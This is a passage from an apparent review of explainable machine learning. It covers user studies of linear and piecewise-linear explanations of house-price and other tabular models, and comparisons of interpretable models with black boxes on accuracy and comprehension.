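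In the user study, 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan saw the weights of a two-attribute logistic model and of its three-piece version, without being told what kinds of model they were. For six changes of input, participants predicted whether each model's output would rise or fall and by roughly how much. They were right more often about the three-piece version, by 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and by 23 to 50 points for size (95% confidence intervals). When asked about the size of the logistic model's change, participants most often answered "don't know".

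Hiding the type of model put the logistic version at a disadvantage, because someone who knows the formula can calculate the answer. The study also scored each answer against the model the question was about, so it does not show how well a person would understand the original logistic model from the three-piece version. For Alice and Bob, the 31 points would be wrong by 5 and 6.5 points. Thirteen participants found the three-piece model easier to use and one found the logistic model easier, but the most common answer was "neither".

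### Whether people notice an unfaithful explanation

People can ignore an explanation if they can tell that it is unfaithful. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) tested whether faithfulness affects trust, using classifiers that detect offensive tweets. One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, 3%.

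Each explanation highlighted four words in a tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier (faithful) or random words (unfaithful). As a check, the researchers ran the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The classifiers gave the original label in at least 97% of cases with the influential words and in 72% to 77% with the random words. Guessing would match the original label 50% of the time, so even the random words carried some information.

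The analysis covered 286 people. Each labelled 15 tweets alone, labelled them again with a classifier's help, and then rated 19 statements about trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Average self-reported trust. Higher numbers mean more trust.*

Accuracy affected trust most, since participants trusted every version of a more accurate classifier more than any version of a less accurate one. For the most accurate classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered reported trust by about the same amount compared with no explanation. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, only highlighting random words lowered trust, and for the least accurate one, neither kind of highlighting made a significant difference.

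Papenmeier and colleagues measured behaviour by counting how often people abandoned a correct label because the classifier contradicted it. With the most accurate classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases when the influential words were highlighted, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. Faithful highlighting therefore made people more likely to accept the classifier's errors. These percentages are uncertain because the classifier made so few errors that each person had only about one chance to be misled, and the researchers want the measure validated.

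Random words are also much easier to recognise as a bad explanation than a straight line drawn through a curved response. Highlighting "the" in an offensive tweet looks odd, but "$100,000 per extra thousand square feet" looks reasonable to a reader who has nothing to compare it with. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept explanations that seem meaningful but are not faithful. The people who read the bike-rental equation described a steady rise in demand through the day, but nobody asked them whether they believed it.

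### Reading too much into a faithful explanation

Even perfect faithfulness doesn't prevent misunderstanding. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, explained models simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, a logistic regression and a decision tree that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Each of the 200 participants, all recruited online in the United Kingdom, saw four types of explanation for one of the models:

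- a bar chart of how important each attribute is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes with two of the attributes while the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual, such as "had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, the model would have predicted a low risk"
- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with its coefficients

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. After seeing the bar chart of importance, for instance, participants might read that increasing BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. This is impossible to infer, because the bars show the size of an attribute's influence but not its direction. With the map of two attributes, they read that these were the most influential of all, which the map can't show either.

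People understood the bar chart and the map best, but also over-interpreted them most often. The counterfactual and the model itself were harder to understand but misled fewer people. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation did not settle the question. Each type of explanation had its own statements, so some differences between types may come from how tempting those statements were.

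The mistake about BMI and insulin resembles the one that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about, except that here people inferred a direction from importance scores that have no sign. A linear weight gives a direction, but it can lead people to assume, also without support, that the same rate applies everywhere.

Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. A general description is unlikely to be enough, since their participants already had a short text about the purpose of each explanation, and the text for the map even stated that the other attributes stayed fixed. For a linear trend, a more specific warning would give the range in which the rate holds. An explanation made of several straight pieces includes this information by design.

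## User studies of explanations made of several straight lines

Two experiments, both from Brian Lim's laboratory at the National University of Singapore, have tested whether people benefit from an explanation that gives more than one rate of change. In one, participants learned a set of weights for ordinary houses and a correction for large ones. In the other, participants estimated a house's price from similar houses, whose known prices the explanation adjusted in steps. Lim also co-wrote COGAM and the comparison of weights with trees by Rawshan and colleagues, so this part of the evidence depends heavily on one group and its test methods.

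### A base and a correction

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) borrow from teaching the idea that an explanation could cover typical cases first and then only what is different about the rest. Physics students, for example, first learn Newton's mechanics, which works at ordinary speeds, and later learn how relativity changes it at very high speeds.

Their method splits the cases at one value of one attribute. The larger group gets an ordinary linear model with weights wⱼ, the base. The smaller group gets the same weights plus corrections Δwⱼ:

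g(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ for typical cases

g(x) = Σ (wⱼ + Δwⱼ)xⱼ for the others

Both sums include a constant. The method chooses all the weights together by minimising

loss = Σ (g(x) − f(x))² + λ Σ |Δwⱼ|

where f is the black-box model. The first term measures unfaithfulness. The second pushes corrections towards exactly zero, so that the reader has fewer numbers to learn, and a larger λ removes more of them. A linear model tree with a single split, a small relative of the trees that Lahiri and Edakunni fitted around single cases, finds where to divide the data.

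For house prices, f was a random forest trained on the King County sales with four attributes. The split fell at 2,500 square feet, and the participants' screen showed these rounded weights:

| | Every house | Added from 2,500 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Each bathroom | $25k | 0 |
| Each 1,000 sq ft of living area | $95k | +$120k |
| Each point of building grade | $140k | 0 |
| Each year of age | $3.1k | +$0.76k |
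| Constant | −$917k | −$371k |

An extra thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $215,000 to the price of a larger one. This explanation has eight numbers, while two independent linear models would have ten.

Dropping those two numbers changed the value the explanation assigns to a bathroom. When Bo and colleagues fitted the two groups independently, a bathroom added $16,000 to a smaller house and $57,000 to a larger one. With the correction set to zero, it adds $25,000 to both. The rate for living area in smaller houses also differs between the two versions ($63,000 and $95,000 per thousand square feet). Size, grade and number of bathrooms probably rise together in this data, so quite different weights could reproduce the forest's prices almost equally well.

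The pieces also don't join up, because the loss doesn't require them to. For a 15-year-old house of exactly 2,500 square feet, the correction comes to 300 + 11 − 371, or about −$60,000. If the owner of a 2,450-square-foot house added 100 square feet, the explanation would show the price falling by about $44,000, although the price rises with size in both pieces. This makes the explanation badly misleading about an extension that crosses the split, but doesn't affect questions about houses on one side of it. The participants never had to answer a question that crossed the split.

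### How closely the lines followed the forest

Bo and colleagues compared this explanation with a single global line, two separate lines, and LIME's local lines, where a "line" is a linear model with several attributes. They repeated the comparison on heart disease data, split at age 58, and car fuel economy data, split at 92 horsepower.

| | One line | Two separate lines | Base plus correction | Local lines |
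|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices ($k) | 68.4 | 48.5 | 53.8 | 32.4 |
| – under 2,500 sq ft | 54.3 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 26.9 |
| – 2,500 sq ft or more | 107.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 47.0 |
| Heart disease (points of risk) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Fuel economy (mpg) | 1.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

*Mean absolute error against the random forest's output.*

Splitting the house data once reduced the error by $19,900, and base plus correction kept $14,600 of that reduction. On the other two datasets it kept over 90% of the gain. The penalty therefore reduces faithfulness only a little, at least with four attributes and one split. But for large houses, both two-part explanations differ from the forest's predicted price by more than $85,000 on average, so most of the error there remains even with a second line.

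The local lines were by far the most faithful, but the example that Bo and colleagues use to introduce them shows that a faithful line can be a poor guide to a trend. For a 1,500-square-foot house, LIME's explanation matched the forest's predicted price of $336,000 to within 0.1%. Its weights were −$18,000 per thousand square feet and −$7,100 per point of grade. The forest may behave that way in some small region, since its output changes in jumps. Anyone who applied the weights to other houses would conclude that bigger and better-built houses cost less.

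### Predicting the forest's prices

The main experiment took place online. Of the people who tried the screening questions, 336 failed and 160 passed, and those who passed took a median of 96 minutes to finish. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and worked through 30 houses in three stages:

1. They saw only the house's attributes, and estimated both what the explanation would say and what the forest would predict.
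2. They saw the explanation, including the price it gave, and estimated the forest's prediction again.
3. They saw the forest's actual prediction.

In the first stage, participants could type the weights they remembered into the table, and the software did the kind of arithmetic that some participants in the COGAM study complained about. The task therefore tests memory and judgement more than calculation.

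Bo and colleagues report most results for groups pooled together:

| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Time per house, explanation hidden | one line, base plus correction: 46.8 s | two lines, local lines: 55.7 s |
| Error in predicting the explanation's price | two lines, base plus correction: $134k | one line, local lines: $232k |
| Error in predicting the forest, explanation visible | all except one line: $66k | one line: $145k |
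| Error in predicting the forest, explanation hidden | all except one line: $173k | one line: $270k |

People who used the single line answered quickly but were the least accurate at estimating the model's predictions. Those who used base plus correction were just as quick, and their answers were much closer to the forest's predictions. This is the best evidence so far that a piecewise linear explanation can improve on a straight line without slowing people down. It is less certain that base plus correction is faster to use than two separate lines, because the reported test compares pairs of groups and not those two directly.

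Low faithfulness explains only part of the single line's poor result. In the second stage, participants could have copied the explanation's price. Half of the test houses were large, so if they resembled the rest of the data, copying the single line would have produced an average error of about $81,000, but the participants' error was $145,000. They evidently moved away from the line's estimate in a way that increased their error, and the paper does not explain why.

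The even split between small and large houses also helped the two-part explanations. Judging by the averages in the faithfulness table, only about 27% of the houses in the data were large. The single line does worst on large houses, so a test with the same mix of houses as the data would probably have shown a smaller gap.

Local explanations worked well while participants could see them. Once the explanations were hidden, these participants did worse on large houses than those who had learned one of the two-part explanations. How much worse is unclear. The paper reports an average error of $292,800 for the local explanations, but gives $104,600 both as the average error for the two-part explanations and as the difference between the two. If $104,600 is the difference, the average error for the two-part explanations was $188,200, which fits the overall results better.

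Local lines would understandably be hard to generalise from, because a person who has seen 30 houses has seen 30 sets of weights, some with opposite signs. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found a similar problem in simulations and then in tests with people. When a model had a broad trend with small wiggles on top, faithful explanations captured the wiggles but missed the trend. Robust explanations, which vary less between similar cases, were best for "what if" questions, while sparse ones were best when people had to predict the output under time pressure. Bo and colleagues tested only prediction, so their ranking may not hold for someone deciding whether to build an extension.

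The experiment also had no group without an explanation. Everyone saw the forest's actual prediction after each house, and people can learn a lot about prices from 30 answers. So although the experiment can rank the explanations, it can't show how much people learned from each one.

### What people remember

Memorability was the main reason for replacing two separate lines with a base and a correction. In an earlier interview study with 14 students, one participant expected the correction to be easier to remember "because there are fewer numbers". Another thought the additions would take more time.

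To measure memory directly, Bo and colleagues asked the 160 participants at the end of the session to enter the weights for houses in general, typical houses and large houses. The kind of explanation made no significant difference for most weights, but it did for the constant. People who had learned base plus correction gave answers $456,000 (give or take $185,000) closer to the correct value than people who had learned one line or local lines. They were only slightly closer than people who had learned two separate lines, and that difference was not statistically significant.

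The constant is large because it offsets the other contributions; a grade of 7 alone adds $980,000. Anyone who forgets the constant will misestimate the price by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it isn't a trend. The experiment found no clear benefit for memory of the rates for bathrooms, living area, grade and age, which describe how the price responds to a change.

The comparison was also uneven because both groups had to infer some of the answers. People who had seen one global line were asked about typical and large houses separately, a distinction their explanation had not made. People who had seen local lines had never been shown general weights. Part of their error may therefore not be due to forgetting.

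For these reasons I would not read the experiment as showing that base plus correction is easier to remember than two lines.

Participants also entered the weights only minutes after using them, at the end of a single session, and Bo and colleagues say that longer studies are needed. People may forget thresholds faster than weights, as they seemed to in the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues. A piecewise linear explanation contains both, and a reader who remembers "$120,000 more per thousand square feet" but forgets the size at which that rate starts will apply it to the wrong houses. Bo and colleagues used one threshold and four attributes. They expect more splits to give users more to learn, and mention that real applications can involve about 100 attributes.

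### Adjusting the price of a known house

Property valuers usually find similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjust each sale price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing, called the subject. Zhang and colleagues turned this practice into an explanation method, which they place between lines and curves in their trade-off diagram.

The adjustments follow a trace, which is a path from the comparable to the subject through a series of hypothetical houses. Along step t, the explanation is a straight line:

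g(x) = wₜ·x + bₜ for x between χₜ₋₁ and χₜ

Here χ₀ is the comparable, the last χ is the subject, and those in between are the hypothetical houses. Neighbouring steps must agree on the price where they meet, which fixes every constant after the first:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)·χₜ

This condition prevents jumps like the one that base plus correction produced at 2,500 square feet. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and the hypothetical houses to bring the trace close to the model's outputs.

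The earlier model f(x) = 100 + 25x² shows why steps can help. Suppose a comparable house with 2,000 square feet sold for $125,000, exactly what the model predicts, and the subject house has 4,000 square feet. The model's rate at the comparable is $50,000 per thousand square feet. A linear adjustment at that rate gives $225,000 for the subject, $100,000 below the model's price of $325,000. A trace that stops at 3,000 square feet uses 50 + 75x for the first step and −50 + 125x for the second. The steps add $75,000 and $125,000, which brings the total to the model's price.

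### Five terms in the loss

Many traces connect the same two houses. Zhang and colleagues choose among them with a weighted sum of five terms, one for faithfulness and four for ease of reading. On the house-price data, they kept the faithfulness weight at 1 and varied the other four.

| Term | What it penalises | Effect of a larger weight | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the gap between the trace and the model | – | 1 |
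| Sparsity | the total distance that attributes move over all steps | fewer adjustments, less faithful | 10 |
| Disjointness | the largest number of times any attribute changes | fewer adjustments; faithfulness drops sharply beyond 10 | 10 |
| Monotonicity | attributes or prices that reverse direction | almost no fewer reversals, less faithful | 1 |
| Evenness | price changes of unequal size | much more even at 1, then little gain and less faithful | 1 |

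All four made the trace less faithful. Monotonicity had the worst trade-off because it reduced faithfulness for almost no benefit. It also makes it harder to show trends that change direction, such as the rise and fall of the earlier model x(4 − x).

Disjointness also means that each attribute may change only once, so the trace contains one straight step for living area, one for age, and so on. In the example above, the stop at 3,000 square feet would disappear, leaving a single step at $100,000 per thousand square feet. That figure is correct for the whole change but hides the change in slope at that point. The trace then resembles a series of the forward effects that Scholbeck and colleagues recommend, one per attribute.

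The order of the steps matters when attributes interact. For example, the earlier model adds $20,000 only if a house has both a garage and a driveway, so a trace that starts from a house with neither assigns the full $20,000 to whichever it adds last. SHAP avoids this by averaging over all orders.

In an example from the study's tutorial, the comparable sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, improving its condition by one point adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to downtown adds $44,800, which gives an adjusted price of $570,700. The model's predictions are $554,400 for the comparable and $504,600 for the subject, a fall of $49,800, but the three adjustments add up to a fall of only $29,300. A trace can therefore misstate the model's response considerably, even when the loss includes faithfulness.

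### Better estimates by computer

Zhang and colleagues tested the trace on data about houses, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. They compared it with three simpler explanations: a weighted average of the unadjusted comparables, a linear regression fitted to the comparables, and linear adjustments from a LIME model around each comparable. The trace was closest to both the model's predictions and the true values. Linear adjustments came next, and regression did about as badly as the unadjusted average.

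The regression was unlikely to perform well. It needed a weight for each of a house's six attributes, plus a constant, and the researchers fitted it to between one and eight comparable houses. With fewer than seven houses, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly.

The comparison with linear adjustments is also slightly uneven. LIME fits its line around the comparable and then extends it to the subject, which may be far away. The trace is fitted to the model's outputs along the whole route, including the subject. Its faithfulness at the subject therefore comes partly from the fitting, so the result is weaker evidence of how well straight pieces describe the model elsewhere.

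The same construction makes the adjusted prices of the comparables similar. Several traces aimed at one prediction will tend to end close together even when that prediction is wrong, so their closeness doesn't justify more confidence in it. Zhang and colleagues count the narrower range between the lowest and highest adjusted price as an advantage, and one student in a preliminary study said that the small differences gave him "greater confidence".

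### Better estimates by people

In the main experiment, 330 people recruited online estimated either house prices or salaries, taking a median of 52 minutes. Each person saw one of the four explanations, with one to four comparables per case. They gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the estimate.

Only the trace helped people more than plain examples did, reducing their errors and narrowing the ranges they gave. Linear adjustments had been clearly better than plain examples in the computer tests, but they did not significantly help people. Adding comparables kept improving the computed estimates, but people's errors fell from one comparable to two and rose again from three to four.

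Participants were estimating true values, so the experiment does not show whether they understood the model. With both kinds of adjustment, the screen displayed the model's prediction for the subject, so participants did not have to work it out. Some students in the preliminary study used the comparables to correct the model. For example, one raised his estimate for the subject when the model's predictions for the known houses were all too low. This is a sensible use of examples, but it is quite different from learning how the model responds to living area.

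The result also does not show that the steps themselves helped. The trace's totals were more accurate than those of the linear adjustments, which could explain the result, and its steps stayed hidden until the user clicked a button. Several students called the expanded table overwhelming, and one stopped opening it after a few practice cases. In the main experiment, people rated the details of the trace slightly below the other parts of the screen, but the difference was not significant. A future experiment could test whether the steps help by giving one group the trace's totals without them.

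Only one of the six attributes in the salary data, years of experience, is a number. Moving an employee from Romania to Turkey changes the predicted salary, but there is no slope between the two countries. The trace's advantage did not differ significantly between the salary and house data, which suggests that the advantage may come more from accurate adjustments than from following curves.

### What valuers made of the hypothetical houses

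Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. They liked adjustments that changed one attribute at a time, because this matches how they work. They did not mind non-monotonic adjustments, since real adjustments go both up and down, and one would have accepted several steps for the same attribute if that better showed its non-linear influence. A very large adjustment made them suspect that the comparable property was a poor choice.

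Their main doubt was about the houses in the middle of the trace, which never sold and whose prices come from the model. One valuer considered them unreliable for that reason and warned that basing each adjustment on the last could increase the uncertainty. Another, who often struggles to find enough comparables, saw them as "additional references". Using them that way would treat the model's predictions as market evidence, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers to label these houses clearly as hypothetical.

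## Comparisons of simple models with the complex models they might replace

The explanations tested so far describe a black box that stays in use. Rudin would instead replace the black box with a model that people can read, which is its own exact explanation. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy it loses and whether people understand the simpler model better.

### The case for replacement

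Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For tables with meaningful attributes, she argues, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as boosted trees or a neural network once an analyst has prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly in a way that a benchmark on fixed data cannot measure.

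Cynthia Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one error.

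The algorithm behind the list minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

This has the same form as LIME's formula, but here λ is the minimum share of cases that another rule must correct to be worth adding. With λ = 0.01, the rule must correct at least 1% of the cases.

Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. A good but imperfect surrogate may also predict the true outcomes well enough to replace the black box, and an analyst can easily check whether it does.

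*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by interactions among many attributes, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Rudin's claim allows for such cases, since she denies only that accuracy and interpretability inevitably conflict. She also concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build.

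Another reply is that people may have to explain a model they cannot replace. A hospital may have bought the model from a supplier, and a journalist investigating COMPAS has no power to change it. Replacement also doesn't help with past decisions. A lender who must tell an applicant why it refused a loan last year has to explain the model that made the decision, even if it has since adopted a better one. For organisations that keep an opaque model, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, recommends a readable proxy that approximately explains it.

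Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and understanding

Arguments about replacing a complex model with a simple one often confuse three gaps: the difference in accuracy between the two models, the difference between a surrogate's output and that of the black box it approximates (faithfulness), and the difference between a person's answers about either model and what that model actually does (understanding).

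In the house price example, the accuracy gap can change while the faithfulness gap stays the same. Suppose f(x) = 100 + 25x² gives the correct average price for every size, and real sales scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $100,000. The typical error (RMSE) is then $100,000 for f and about $104,000 for the single straight line, so replacing f with the line raises the error by only 4%. If sales scatter by only $20,000, the errors are $20,000 and $35,900, and the line's error is 80% higher. The typical difference between the line and f is $29,800 in both cases.

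Noisy outcomes can therefore make it hard to detect the error introduced by replacing a curve with a straight line. At 2,000 square feet, the line still rises twice as fast as market prices do. "$100,000 per extra thousand square feet" would explain the new model exactly but would be bad advice for an owner planning an extension.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for each attribute, fitting only an overall level. They then compute the predictor's R² on new cases, against the true outcomes to measure accuracy and against the black box's predictions to measure faithfulness. They describe the test as an automated version of forward simulation, but acknowledge that it measures what a formula can extract from an explanation, not what a person can understand.

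### The cost across 90 datasets

In a 2022 study summarised in the INSEAD article, Sofie Goethals and colleagues measured how the accuracy gap varies across 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements, such as leaves, rules or coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines with curved boundaries, and very large versions of the readable models. For each dataset, they compared the best readable model with the best black box by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

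The black box performed better on 62 datasets, or 69%. The drop in performance from using a readable model was small on most datasets and very large on a few, while on a few others the readable model was much better. The black box's advantage tended to be larger where a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly, and smaller where the data contained more noise, as in the house-price calculation.

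The INSEAD Knowledge article says that a readable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. The study's own count supports that for only 31% and shows a loss on the other 69%. The article may be counting small losses as no loss, but it doesn't say so.

Goethals and colleagues also trained readable models on the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. These surrogates predicted the true outcomes slightly better than readable models trained directly, but the advantage was clear only on datasets where the black box had outperformed the readable models. The black box may filter out noise before the simple model learns from its predictions. However, the researchers used test scores to choose the best surrogate from five methods and the best directly trained model from three, and the wider choice alone would favour the surrogates. Eshbaugh's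 experiments give another reason for caution, because several linear surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained on the data.

The study scored the surrogates against the true outcomes, so its "cost of explainability" measures the accuracy lost by using a surrogate, not how faithfully the surrogate explained the black box. The study's limit of seven elements also excluded additive curve models, which are now the main readable competitors.

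### Are simple types of model easier to understand?

Also in 2022, *It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, measured both accuracy and understanding. One task used 1,044 records to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail. The other used about 21,600 sales to predict which houses in King County would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its pupils and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they reported precision among the quarter of cases with the highest model scores as well as overall accuracy.

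| Model | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The accuracy gap between a readable model and a black box depends on the decision being made as well as on the data. The best black box beat the best readable model by about one percentage point in overall accuracy on each task. Its lead was seven points for the houses most likely to be expensive. If assessors inspected a quarter of all the houses, they would make about 380 more correct choices with the black box.

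For the user study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black box, with or without SHAP scores, and one readable model, which was a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. Everyone also saw how important each attribute was to each model overall. Participants predicted each model's output for one pupil or house and named the model's most important attribute.

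Black boxes and readable models did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, on either task, and people found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree were the worst at naming the most important attribute, and often chose the one at the top of the diagram. Bell and colleagues conclude that a model's type does not determine how explainable it is, and suggest that extra information can confuse people.

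That conclusion is a fair warning against judging models by type, but it is weaker evidence that black boxes are equally understandable. With about 160 answers per group, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of nearly ten percentage points. In the education study, people were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP scores, although they could not calculate it. They probably combined the list of important attributes with what they already knew about pupils. People can answer yes or no correctly that way without knowing how the output changes with an attribute, and the study asked no "what if" questions to test this.

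The user study used the random forest as its black box rather than the more accurate boosted trees. The forest's precision in the top quarter was no higher than that of linear regression for pupils or the decision tree for houses. Participants therefore never compared a readable model with a black box that beat every readable alternative on this measure, which the researchers considered the most relevant to policy.

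### Current accuracy gaps

The strongest complex models for tables now include tabular foundation models. These networks are trained in advance on many tables and can predict from a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts their usual advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. The leading readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds a curve for each attribute from many small trees and, by default, adds surfaces for selected pairs of attributes.

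Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 datasets, which they selected by hand from 1,053. For each dataset they calculated the percentage by which the best method's error was lower than each other method's, then averaged these percentages.

| Method, tuned and combined across settings | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|
| Neural network (RealMLP) | 6.4% |
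| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 8.3% |
| EBM | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 30.6% |

Even the neural network is 6.4% behind, because different methods win on different datasets. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative, and implies that the EBM's error is roughly 7% higher than the boosted trees' and the linear model's about 32% higher. Erickson and colleagues' ratings, calculated from head-to-head results, imply that the EBM would beat the boosted trees on about one dataset in five.

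These are relative errors, so they can sound larger than they are. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, a model with 14.4% lower error has an AUC of 0.914.

On some data, even a linear model performs almost as well as the best model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. They first removed an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, two attributes that reveal the diagnosis. Logistic regression then had an AUC of 0.8405, compared with 0.8430 for the EBM, 0.8439 for the boosted trees CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth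 of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable", because the EBM stayed within their preset margin of 0.005. But all ten models fell within 0.0045 of one another, so that margin could not distinguish any of them. Curves performed almost no better than straight lines. Many of the survey's attributes are yes-or-no answers, for which a line and a curve are equivalent.

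The gap can be much larger when the outcome is a quantity. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared linear models with EBMs on six datasets, first with one curve per attribute and then with pairs added. Four of them show the range:

| Dataset and measure | Linear | One curve per attribute | Curves and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (RMSE, lower is better) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
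| Adult income (AUC, higher is better) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

For bike rentals, replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves reduces its error by 30%, and adding interactions between pairs of features then halves the remaining error. As in the summaries of bike-rental networks, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. For diabetes, neither change affects the error much.

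Terms for pairs of attributes improve the predictions most on the bike data, but they are also the hardest part of the model to read. Koike argues that the fitted surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike proposes using a sum of 15 smooth hills or valleys instead, each over two attributes. This model's error on bike rentals is 66.0, a third lower than with curves for single attributes and a third higher than with the irregular surfaces. The accuracy gap between readable and complex models therefore depends on what counts as readable, and Koike did not test whether people find the hills easier to read.

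*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. It compared 16 readable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. On the 137 with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, most methods' scores overlapped heavily and there was no stable ranking.

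The way researchers score yes-or-no predictions probably explains part of this contrast. Whether the model f values a house at more than $200,000 depends only on whether the house is larger than 3,000 square feet. The straight line gives the same answers if the analyst sets its cut-off at $233,300, the price it predicts for that size. The AUC depends only on how a model orders the cases, and the line orders the houses perfectly. A small gap on such scores supports using the simple model for decisions or rankings, but it is poor evidence that the trend is straight.

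These benchmarks leave out linear model trees and other models made of several straight pieces, so they do not show how much accuracy users would lose by choosing one. TabArena also omits neural additive models, which learn each curve with a neural network. Koike tested one of these, NODE-GAM, with one curve per attribute. It matched the EBM on bike rentals (100.2 against 99.8) but was less accurate on California house prices (0.60 against 0.55). Foundation models can also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier model, GAMformer, that takes in a table and produces additive curves in a single pass.

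### Equal accuracy does not make one model an explanation of another

In the heart-attack study, the EBM and TabICL had almost the same AUC, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.83. The EBM's correlation with the tree-based models was about 0.99. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the researchers gave heart-attack cases extra weight when training the EBM but not TabICL. Still, two equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, so replacing TabICL with the EBM could change which patients a hospital flags. The EBM's curves also do not explain TabICL's predictions.

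The same study measured how well standard methods explain a model whose workings are known. The EBM's curves give the exact importance of each attribute to the model overall. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ranked the attributes by this importance and compared the result with the rankings that LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works for any model, produced for the same EBM. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP reached 0.87 with 500 samples. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten attributes included only about six of the true top ten. Some of LIME's disagreement may come from a difference in how importance is defined, since LIME reports local weights and the EBM's ranking uses contributions.

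For this survey, replacing TabICL with the EBM would lower the AUC by 0.001, while keeping a black box and explaining it with LIME could give a seriously wrong account of what drives the predictions. That supports Rudin's advice when the owner is free to change the model. The choice is harder for bike rentals, because a model with one curve per attribute has twice the error of a model that includes pairs of attributes, but people struggle to read the pairs.
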